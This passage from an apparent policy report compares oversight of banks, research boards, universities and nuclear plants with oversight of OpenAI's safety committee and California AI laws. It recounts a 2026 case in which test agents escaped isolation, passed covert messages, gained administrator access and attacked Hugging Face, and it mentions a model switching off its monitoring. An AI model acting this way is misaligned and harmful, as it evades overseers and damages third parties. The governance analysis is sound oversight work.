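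Critics of accreditation often complain that an accreditor can't credibly threaten a large institution. Students at an unaccredited university cannot get federal grants and loans, so withdrawing accreditation would hurt thousands of students who had done nothing wrong. Hardly anyone expected the University of Virginia to lose its accreditation. In June 2012, the same accreditor had voted to withdraw accreditation from Saint Paul's College, a small, financially troubled college in the same state. The college closed the following year.

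In July 2013 a different accreditor threatened a much larger institution, City College of San Francisco, which had around 80,000 students. It announced that it would withdraw the college's accreditation a year later, mainly over the college's finances and governance. The city sued the accreditor, a judge blocked the withdrawal, and the college kept its accreditation throughout. The case supports the critics' point about the final sanction, but the threat still had a large effect. State officials transferred power from the college's elected trustees to an administrator, and enrolment fell sharply.

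The Virginia board also gave in to a threat that few people believed, probably because complying required so little. It only had to change a voting rule, whereas a second year of warnings would have embarrassed it and might have put off donors and future presidents. An AI developer might likewise start keeping better minutes of its safety committee's meetings after a mild public warning. It would have much more reason to resist if complying meant delaying its most profitable model.

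The rule has had limited value. In June 2025 Sullivan's successor, James Ryan, resigned under pressure from the US Justice Department, and the board held no public vote on removing him. A voting procedure can stop two board members from forcing out a president on their own, but it protects a president less when someone persuades them to resign before a vote.

### INPO and Philadelphia Electric

In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty in the control room. Others had been playing video games. On 31 March the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric, the owner that ran the plant, to shut it down.

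The industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), already knew the plant was badly run. INPO's teams, which include staff on loan from other nuclear companies, spend about two weeks at a plant watching people work. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public, but in the 1980s its president, Zack Pate, began revealing them to the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive with a poor grade had to sit among people whose own businesses would suffer if his plant had an accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees described this mutual dependence in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

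INPO had criticised Peach Bottom's management for several years before the shutdown, with little effect. The company's first recovery plan concentrated on operators and managers at the plant, and the NRC sent it back because it did not deal with failings at head office.

In January 1988 Pate wrote a scathing letter about the company's senior management, and the letter reached the company's directors. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and criticised the executives who had let it continue. The company's president resigned within weeks, and its chairman and chief executive retired early that spring. Their replacements recruited a new head of nuclear operations from another company. In August the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, its largest at the time, and fined individual operators. It let the plant begin restarting in April 1989, about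 two years after the shutdown, and supervised the gradual return to full power.

The NRC could keep the plant shut, which cost the company money every day because it had to get electricity elsewhere, but a regulator is usually wary of telling a private company whom to employ. INPO could not keep the plant shut, but it could tell the directors bluntly that their executives were the problem, and they could not easily dismiss the opinion of people who ran similar plants. INPO had expressed similar concerns before the shutdown without persuading the company, so the letter probably worked because the directors needed to satisfy the NRC.

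The industry's mutual insurer also strengthened INPO's position. It already required INPO membership and came to use INPO's grades in setting premiums, so a poor grade could cost a company money even if the NRC did nothing. There is little public evidence that this influenced Philadelphia Electric's directors in 1988, who already faced a far larger loss from the shutdown. Premiums probably matter more when a plant is mediocre but not bad enough to close.

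The directors might have replaced the executives without INPO's letter. Peach Bottom's co-owners were losing money too, and later sued Philadelphia Electric and settled for about $131 million. State regulators were also unlikely to let Philadelphia Electric charge customers for the whole cost of the shutdown. But the executives had survived nine months of these pressures and left soon after the letter, so INPO probably at least made them leave sooner.

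Sleeping on duty resurfaced at Peach Bottom after the reforms. In 2007 a security guard filmed colleagues asleep. The NRC had received a letter about it months earlier but had failed to confirm the allegation. The guards worked for a contractor, and by then the plant had a different operator, Exelon. An oversight body that has passed an inspection can decline again when the managers and contractors change.

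An AI industry body could copy INPO's private grades, but its members would have less reason to be frank. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so an engineer from one company could criticise another's plant without either company gaining customers. AI developers compete directly, and any of them might benefit from a rival's delay. But they share the risk that one company's accident will lead to strict rules for all of them. To use that common interest, the body would need its own permanent inspectors and a regulator able to act on a bad grade.

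### Graded sanctions and conditions for release

The Fed, OHRP and the Virginia accreditor could each do something milder than closing the institution. An AI regulator with the necessary legal powers could respond in steps to a developer whose safety committee receives test results too late:

1. It publishes the finding and gives the developer 60 days to propose a solution.
2. If the plan is inadequate, an outside panel has to approve each release as well as the committee.
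3. If the developer still resists, it may not release any new model, though customers can go on using the existing ones.
4. If it evades that restriction, it also has to stop using its newest models internally, except for safety testing and urgent security work.

The third step resembles the cap on Wells Fargo's growth, but would probably hurt an AI developer much more. A bank that can't grow still has its existing loans, while a developer can lose customers within months if competitors release better models. The fourth step would prevent a developer from responding to a ban on releases by using an unreleased model to build the next one.

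Escalating sanctions work only if the regulator is prepared to use them. In March 2019 the Fed warned Wells Fargo that a third inadequate plan could lead to additional action. The bank then took another 18 months to submit one, and the Fed never tightened the cap. Deadlines set in advance would have left less room for delay. A rule could also automatically impose the next sanction on a developer after two rejected plans, unless the regulator publicly explained why not.

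The regulator also has to decide when to lift the restriction. If it does so as soon as it accepts a plan, the developer may never carry the plan out. If it waits for complete proof, the restriction may last for years and people will press for exceptions. The Fed loosened the Wells Fargo cap in April 2020 so that the bank could make more emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

OHRP's approach at Johns Hopkins partly avoided both problems. An AI regulator could similarly allow low-risk releases, such as a small update to an existing model, once it had accepted a plan. It would allow a more capable model only after watching the committee make several decisions properly. Wells Fargo's second outside review is also worth copying, because it came after the cap was lifted, when the bank had less reason to behave well.

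The conditions also have to be specific. If the condition is just to "improve governance", the board can respond with more planning instead of a change. A better condition would be that at least ten working days before the vote on each of the next six major decisions, every committee member receives the full results and any recommendation to delay.

### Comparing the four cases

| | Wells Fargo | Johns Hopkins | University of Virginia | Philadelphia Electric |
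|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Valuable benefit** | Permission to grow | Federally funded research on people | Accreditation, which gives access to federal student aid | Permission to run the plant |
| **Graded response** | Private letters, then a cap on growth | Suspension with exceptions for existing participants | Warning, with probation and removal in reserve | Private criticism, then shutdown and fines |
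| **Named route back** | Accepted plans, changes in practice, outside review | Accepted plan, then new reviews of riskier studies | Proof of compliance after a year | Recovery plan approved by the NRC, then a restart in stages |
| **Private body** | Outside reviewers, who reported to the Fed | None with power over the university | The accreditor | INPO |
| **Public authority** | The Fed | OHRP | The US Department of Education, which recognises accreditors and controls student aid | The NRC |
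| **Time taken** | 7 years 4 months to lift the cap | 3 days to restart, 13 months to OHRP's favourable review | 1 year | 10 months until the first executive left, 2 years to restart |
| **Other explanations** | New chief executive, Congress, other regulators | Roche's death, the university's own review | Protests, the governor | Cost of the shutdown, the plant's other owners |

Private bodies put pressure on the board in only two of the four cases. One won a rule change at the University of Virginia that demanded little of the board, and another helped remove the leadership of Philadelphia Electric after the government had already shut the company's plant. The other two cases involved public agencies using their own powers. They are good evidence that outside pressure can change an internal oversight body, but weaker evidence that a private AI standards body could do so without government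 backing.

The four cases also overstate the odds of success, because each ended with some reform. Suppose outsiders press 100 boards and 20 of them change. A study of four of those 20 might find that all four had a valuable benefit at stake and a clear route back. But if 60 of the 80 boards that refused had the same two features, those features would be of little use in predicting which boards give in. Testing whether they matter would require a list of every board that outsiders pressed, including those that waited until the regulator lost interest.

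These histories include some of the missing failures. The Fed's letters did not reform Wells Fargo between 2013 and 2017, five months of talks did not reform Duke's IRB, and INPO's early criticism did not reform Peach Bottom. In all three cases, the outsiders had identified the right problem well before anyone used leverage to force a change.

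## OpenAI's safety committee under the attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shareholders, and it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the restructuring. This gave them leverage over the company for about a year. In October 2025, both agreed not to oppose the plan if OpenAI met certain conditions, several of which concern its Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

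### Why OpenAI needed the attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit that operated in California. A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or vaguely defined to sue when its directors misuse its assets, so American states give that job to their attorneys general. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

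In December 2024, a California deputy attorney general wrote to OpenAI to ask about its assets and its plan to convert to a for-profit company, The Markup (2025) reports. He pointed to clauses in OpenAI's founding documents under which its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose". Had OpenAI gone ahead over an objection, either California or Delaware could have asked a court to stop it. OpenAI also had until the end of 2025 to restructure, after which SoftBank could cut the $40 billion investment it was leading in the company by as much as half.

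OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The company dropped that part in May 2025 after discussions with both attorneys general and, by its own account, civic leaders. Elon Musk, a co-founder, was also suing over the conversion, so the attorneys general were not the only source of pressure.

The company fought its other challengers harder. In a letter to California that May, OpenAI (2025) defended the revised plan and said it was confident that "a full and accurate understanding of the facts" would support it. Later that year it used the Musk lawsuit to subpoena several nonprofit groups that had criticised the restructuring, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. The groups saw this as intimidation. None of them could block the restructuring, so OpenAI did not have to negotiate with them.

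Critics thought the revised plan weakened the nonprofit while appearing to preserve it. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the company's directors might have to balance profit against the public benefit, whereas the old structure had put the mission first. The final terms address that objection only for decisions about safety and security.

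### What the memorandum gives the committee

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is dated 27 October 2025, the day before the restructuring took effect. Seven of its provisions directly affect the SSC.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Place** | The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board, not the company's | Members other than the chair may sit on both boards |
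| **Approval** | A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security | The contract is not public |
| **Halting a release** | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds | The clause does not mention training or internal use |
| **Chair** | The chair stays off the company's board but may attend all its meetings, and receives what its directors receive | The clause does not cover information that managers keep from the directors |
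| **Grounds for decisions** | On safety and security, the company's directors and the SSC may consider only the mission | An outsider would need minutes or testimony to prove a breach |
| **Resources** | The company provides the nonprofit with reasonable staff and technology free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement | Nothing is reserved for the SSC |
| **Changes** | The nonprofit warns the attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority | He gets notice, not a veto |

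The committee's power to halt a release even when a model falls below the risk thresholds is useful because a developer's thresholds cover only the dangers it thought of when it wrote them. Without this clause, managers could argue that the committee had no grounds to object to a model that had passed every required test.

The rule on grounds for decisions is more unusual. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally weigh shareholders' profits against other interests, but this rule bars them from considering those profits. If a two-week delay would cost $250 million, the directors may not count that loss as a reason to refuse the delay.

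However, a director could still consider money when interpreting OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The director might sincerely believe that this requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful competitors, which takes revenue. An auditor could check whether the minutes mention the share price, but would find it much harder to tell whether an argument about the mission was really about profit.

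Most of these powers already existed. The memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and it bases the committee's authority on a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. The attorneys general usefully stopped OpenAI from quietly removing those powers but added little to them.

### What the attorneys general kept for themselves

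California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also obtained the right to regular meetings with OpenAI. Members of the nonprofit's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior managers every quarter, but nobody from the SSC has to attend. OpenAI promised to give the office "timely information about its operations" before those meetings.

The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that weakens the nonprofit's rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review any of these events. He cannot use the same clause to have an expert examine an SSC decision on a release, because a release is not one of the listed events.

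The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes under the memorandum, which neither side can end alone and which sets no penalty for a breach. Bonta's decision not to object was conditional on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked him to revisit the deal because of evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. By then, unwinding the restructuring would have been much harder than objecting to it beforehand, because investors had relied on it when they put in money.

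Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Her Statement of No Objection contains nearly the same commitments as the memorandum, including the SSC's power to halt releases, the chair's access to the company's board and advance notice of significant governance changes. OpenAI would therefore have to satisfy both states before weakening the shared commitments.

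### What the conditions leave out

Neither state required a standing auditor. When competition authorities approve a merger on conditions, they often require the merged company to pay for a monitor, who checks that the company keeps its promises and reports to the authority. A monitor at OpenAI could have read the SSC's minutes, compared them with the dates of test results, and told the attorneys general whether the approval right worked.

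The SSC also doesn't have to publish its decisions or give reasons for them, even to the attorneys general. OpenAI must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission, but the memorandum does not require the report to mention the SSC, so OpenAI could cover only grants and scientific discoveries.

A third omission is independent staff. The clause on resources lets the nonprofit borrow the company's employees, who would then be examining decisions made by the managers who set their pay. The nonprofit could easily afford to hire its own. It had $167 billion in December 2026, according to the headline of Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In March it planned to give away at least $1 billion within the year, and ten safety analysts at $1 million each would cost 1% of that.

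### The committee's record

The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

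Sworn testimony is better evidence than a company announcement, although Kolter was describing his own committee. He established that it sometimes slows a release, which a purely ceremonial body would not do. The public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. Managers would have no reason to resist a minor delay, such as three days to finish a test. The public would learn much more from a case in which the committee wanted to hold a profitable model that managers were determined to release.

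### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the committee on something other than a release. The models involved were in OpenAI's own research environment, where the company was measuring their ability to hack. Not For Private Gain put together this sequence from statements by OpenAI and others:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **May** | Models in training find a way to reach the internet without permission. From 12 May, agents that are supposed to be isolated leave one another messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team notices but does not understand the significance |
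| **27 June** | Staff link suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advise that stopping it is not required |
| **4 July** | Agents crash an internal server. OpenAI repairs it, which also wipes the message board |
| **7 July** | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. At about this time, the agents find another way to communicate |
| **11–13 July** | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face. They run code on its servers, steal credentials and copy private code, in more than 17,000 separate actions |
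| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| **21 July** | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI acknowledges that the tools it uses to check models' reasoning for misbehaviour were not running on these evaluations.

OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing its investigation, but has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the message board, the June alert or the crashed server before the attack. If nobody did, the committee lacked information. If somebody did and the evaluations continued, the committee either made a bad judgement or could not stop them. An accreditor would recommend different changes in each case, and would need the committee's papers to know which case applies.

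The memorandum would not have guaranteed that the committee heard about the June alert. The committee's chair receives whatever the company's directors receive, but staff who thought the alert too minor to stop an evaluation would have been unlikely to send it to the directors.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI needed the committee's approval to resume the evaluations on 7 July. The approval right covers actions on safety and security in "model development and deployment", which could include restarting tests that had crashed a server. But a committee of part-time directors cannot approve every test that a large laboratory runs, so the contract may limit its approval to releases and major policies. When a model gets around its restrictions, a workable rule would require staff to log it the same day, tell the committee, and get its approval before restarting the test.

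### What outsiders could confirm

Not For Private Gain's September review is the most detailed public check on the conditions, but it is an advocate's. Its authors come from Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, two groups that opposed the restructuring, and Encode was among the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed. They went through 20 commitments and graded each one:

| Grade | Commitments |
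|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 |
| Too early to tell | 2 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |

Even determined critics found no definite breach, but they could confirm compliance with only five commitments. Three of those were to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California, leave its mission unchanged and keep its charter on its website. The critics had to presume that the SSC still had its approval right, because OpenAI has published nothing about the contract.

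The three potential breaches concern the mission-only rule, the nonprofit's resources and the independence of the company's directors. On the mission-only rule, the review argues that the warnings before the Hugging Face attack raise doubts about whether OpenAI was putting safety first. The doubts are fair, but carelessness could explain the same events without any director having considered profits. OpenAI gave a general answer later, in response to California's lawsuit. It said that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

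The complaint about resources is stronger, because the review found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the SSC. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's hires that March were to run grant programmes, finances and operations. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He had been asked about staff for safety research, so he may not have been thinking of the SSC. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how many people work for the committee.

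On independence, the review cites David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, both large enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. The OpenAI Foundation described the two men as experienced leaders of global institutions. Under the memorandum, the company's board itself decides whether a director's outside interests compromise their judgement.

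OpenAI soon dealt with another of the review's complaints. By late October 2026, it needed a second director, in addition to Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the SSC and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. This meets Delaware's version of the condition, which requires two such directors. California's version refers to a "current" director, and OpenAI had promised in *Our structure* that an existing director would "transition" to the nonprofit's board alone. On a strict reading, someone already on both boards should have left the company's board. Christiano probably serves the condition's purpose better than such a director would, because he had never sat on the company's board and knows the technical subject.

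He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His appointment gave the committee expertise but did not solve its shortage of staff, since he is another part-time member.

The first mission report was also due around the end of October. OpenAI had not published one when the review came out in September, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. The review asked for the report to cover how the SSC had used its powers, what it had been told about the incidents, and what staff it had. With that information, outsiders could check several commitments that they now have to assume are being met.

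### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its four outside assessors, California Attorney General Bonta sued the company and its nonprofit in San Francisco Superior Court. A year earlier, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) had announced concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models securely and monitored them closely. The second is that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.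 IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the argument: the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

OpenAI accepts that its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 cyberattacks. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the incidents. The state's more serious accusations are that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, ignored its own policies and put growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on any of these accusations.

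The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta's office served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), or in October, according to IBTimes UK. Both may be right, since the complaint refers to more than one subpoena. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

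OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem common to all the major laboratories. He described the company's response to the attack as extensive and transparent, and said it would keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office, as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company may have lawful reasons to narrow a subpoena, such as legal privilege. But if the state's account is broadly right, the regular meetings and "timely information" promised in 2025 did not give Bonta's office what it needed.

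Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each misleading statement or each customer who relied on one. An order to change how OpenAI tests models would still matter more than the penalties.

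Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum, and the complaint's introduction does not mention it or the SSC. Bonta may have had practical reasons for this. The memorandum mostly settles who holds which powers, and OpenAI could have honoured every such clause while its agents attacked Hugging Face. To prove that directors had put profit before safety, he would need evidence of how they decided, and he was already struggling to get documents. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can instead compare OpenAI's public assurances with what happened.

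The case also puts the attorney general in an odd position, because the charity he supervises is a defendant and any penalty or profits the court takes from it would come out of charitable assets. The suit could still help the SSC if a court ordered OpenAI to report each loss of control to it, or if evidence at trial revealed what the committee's members had known.

A trial could take years, and OpenAI may release many generations of models before a final judgment. A public nuisance case that California cities and counties brought against lead paint makers began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019.

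### How far the conditions reached

Measured against the six powers of outside bodies, the conditions left the strongest ones inside OpenAI.

| Power | Safety and Security Committee | Attorneys general since the restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| **Advise** | Yes | Yes, at regular meetings |
| **See** | What the company's directors receive, and what the committee asks for | Briefings, notices and the approval contract; otherwise they need a subpoena |
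| **Publish** | No duty to publish | Can make allegations public in court |
| **Withhold approval** | Yes, under the contract | No, though they can go to court |
| **Require a change** | Yes, including halting a release | Only through a court |
| **Replace people** | No, but the nonprofit's board can replace the company's directors | No |

In October 2025 the attorneys general could withhold something OpenAI badly wanted, and they used that power to make the company promise that its internal committee could require changes. They kept for themselves mainly the right to receive information. This arrangement makes sense if the committee is independent and well informed. If it isn't, the attorneys general have no quick way to find out and no way to take over the committee's role while they fix the problem.

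The attorneys general might have been able to get more. Missing SoftBank's deadline could have cost OpenAI up to $20 billion, whereas confirming powers the SSC already had required very little of it. A monitor with a small staff would have cost a few million dollars a year. But the attorneys general were reviewing how OpenAI used charitable assets, and a court might have doubted their authority to impose detailed rules on model testing. Their main success was probably keeping the nonprofit in control, which mattered more to them as supervisors of charities.

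The attorneys general could use their leverage only once because it depended on OpenAI wanting to restructure. After the transaction closed, they could enforce the existing terms but could not add an auditor without OpenAI's agreement. The company's planned stock market listing might give them another opportunity if it required an amendment that weakened the nonprofit's rights. They would get 21 days' notice of such an amendment, which is short compared with the year they spent on the restructuring, although they could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and ask a court for more time. An ordinary sale of shares that left the nonprofit's rights unchanged would not require notice.

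The attorneys general did not have this leverage over other developers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but it did not start as a charity, so it had no charitable assets to protect and could list its shares without a similar review. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are owned by or run as ordinary businesses. In September 2026 Bonta said his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If he wants changes to Anthropic's oversight, he will have to use laws that apply to any company, as he did in his November suit.

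## What current AI laws and pledges let an outside body do

The attorneys general had power over OpenAI because it began as a charity. Laws that cover every large developer give outsiders less power. Most require developers to describe their safety work and report serious incidents, but let each developer decide whether anyone outside the company checks its description.

### Five questions about each regime

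The table shows how much each law, proposal or pledge would help a standards body find out, at the end of 2026, whether a developer's safety committee can really delay a release.

| Regime | Must the developer have an audit? | Who picks the auditor? | Does it cover oversight bodies? | Who sees the full report? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | No | The developer, if it wants one | The developer must describe its governance, but nobody has to check it | The state gets incident reports and risk summaries in confidence | Up to $1 million per violation if the developer broke the law or its own framework |
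| **California's SB 813 and AB 1405** | No | The developer | It can, if the developer asks for that | The developer; the auditor keeps a copy for ten years | Nothing automatic, though a court may consider the audit |
| **California's November 2026 recommendations (not law)** | Yes | Possibly the state | That depends on the standards the state writes | State regulators, with nothing blacked out | The state could order a shutdown, but only in an emergency |
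| **New York's RAISE Act** | No | The developer, if it wants one | Much as under SB 53 | The state gets incident reports | Penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice** | Companies that sign the Code promise outside evaluation of their riskiest models, with exceptions | The developer, though the European Commission can send its own experts | The evaluations cover models; the Commission can ask for governance documents | The Commission's AI Office | Required changes, withdrawal of the model from the EU market, or a fine |
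| **White House Accord** | The company promises one | The company | No; the auditor reports to the board committee | The board committee | The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem |

Illinois has gone further on audits than California or New York, and its law appears below with New York's.

### SB 53: disclosure without an auditor

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework, review it every year and follow it. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state's lawmakers, the framework must describe the company's governance structures and its methods for finding and reducing major risks. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish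 a report that covers, among other things, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and a developer that used none can apparently comply by saying so.

An auditor can check a developer's conduct against its framework. If the framework says that a safety committee reviews every release, the developer breaks the law by skipping that review or by making a materially false statement about following the framework. But only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so an auditor who discovers the breach can only report it. The law also sets no minimum powers for the committee, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less in its framework.

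Large AI developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly analysis. These reports would be very useful to an outside standards body, but the law exempts them from public records requests. The exemption protects trade secrets and security details, but it also means that an accreditor cannot read the reports. From 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised yearly summary.

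Many serious incidents never reach the office. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law sets a high bar for what developers must report. A loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. The agents that attacked Hugging Face hurt nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that this part of the definition did not cover the attack. The law has a separate category for models that deceive their developer in ways that show a much higher risk of catastrophe, but the developer is the first to judge whether an incident fits it.

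### How California's audit laws lost their lever

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year. Under the bill's text, the attorney general could have obtained the unredacted audit report on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The successive versions of SB 813 in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill's author first wanted the attorney general to designate private bodies that would certify AI models and withdraw the certificate if a model fell short. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and given certifiers leverage over them because withdrawing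 a certificate would have removed that protection.

Later versions dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission to write standards and choose the verifiers. Lawmakers then dropped the commission too. Under the version that became law on 9 September 2026, the Government Operations Agency, an existing state department, designates independent verification organisations (IVOs) that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also hold working groups on the standards IVOs should use. Removing the presumption left the verifiers with little to offer that developers need, though critics of the original bill could reasonably say that a legal shield was too generous when nobody yet knew how to certify a frontier model.

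The remaining clause applies when someone sues over harm from an AI model. It makes the fact that the company had an audit under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In a summary on Mondaq, a law firm calls the exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

Even a small effect could be worth paying for. If a developer faces a $200 million claim and expects an audit to lower its chance of losing from 50% to 45%, the audit is worth $10 million, about ten times what Brundage and colleagues think a moderate-assurance audit costs. A claimant could also use an unfavourable report against the developer, so developers will most want audits they expect to pass. The clause refers to having an audit, not passing one, so a court would have to decide for itself whether the auditor had examined anything important.

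### AB 1405: a register of auditors

AB 1405, which Newsom signed with SB 813, regulates AI auditors. It applies to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a safety committee reviewed each release, as the developer's SB 53 framework promised, would probably be covered, but a test of how well a model can write malware might not be.

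From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers or carries out such an audit in California must register with the Government Operations Agency. The auditor has to describe its services and procedures and list any accreditations it holds, but it does not need to hold any. Customers can learn from the registration who the auditor is and how it says it works, but the state does not test its competence. Expertise is assessed under SB 813's voluntary designation.

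The independence rules are fairly strict. Mondaq's summary describes three main prohibitions:

- An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It may not evaluate its own earlier work.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the developer for the matter under audit.

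METR would have to work out how the ban on conflicting interests applies to the free computing credits it accepts from developers. That may depend on what the agency considers reasonable. A strict reading would exclude METR, one of the few organisations that can do the work.

None of these rules changes who chooses and pays the auditor, which was one of the main things the researchers in Gujarat changed. A developer can still drop an auditor after a critical report. AB 1405 also treats licensed accountants in good standing as meeting some of the independence and reporting requirements. This brings in large, well-staffed firms, but an accounting licence is no evidence that someone can interpret a test for deceptive behaviour.

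The rules on what an audit report must contain are more promising. Every report must include the audit's scope, results, supporting documents and limits, remedies for any faults identified, and an account of whether the company kept to its internal safety standards. In the invented case of the model that switched off its monitoring, an auditor who could not get the draft of 13 March would have to disclose that in the report. But the report would go to the developer, who, as Mondaq describes the law, doesn't have to publish it or send it to the state.

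The agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general. From 2029, a removed auditor will no longer be allowed to do this work in California. But a developer whose auditor is removed can stop having audits, whereas a publicly listed company must still have its accounts audited.

### When the register opens

Newsom shortened the timetable nine days after signing the two laws. Under the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the date in SB 813, and set up the register of auditors by 1 December 2027. The Mondaq summary gives both May and December for the register. December is correct because the order sets that date for the section of the Government Code that Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*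 links to the register.

Unregistered auditors may keep working for more than a year after the register opens. An accreditor that wanted to influence how California defines a competent verifier would have to do so through the working groups before May 2027.

### "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond"

The September order also asked state agencies to consult national experts on four possible changes to the law. These would require large developers to let verifiers work on site, have their safety frameworks and risk assessments independently checked, build a tested way to shut down a model, and report more kinds of incidents in which they lose control of one.

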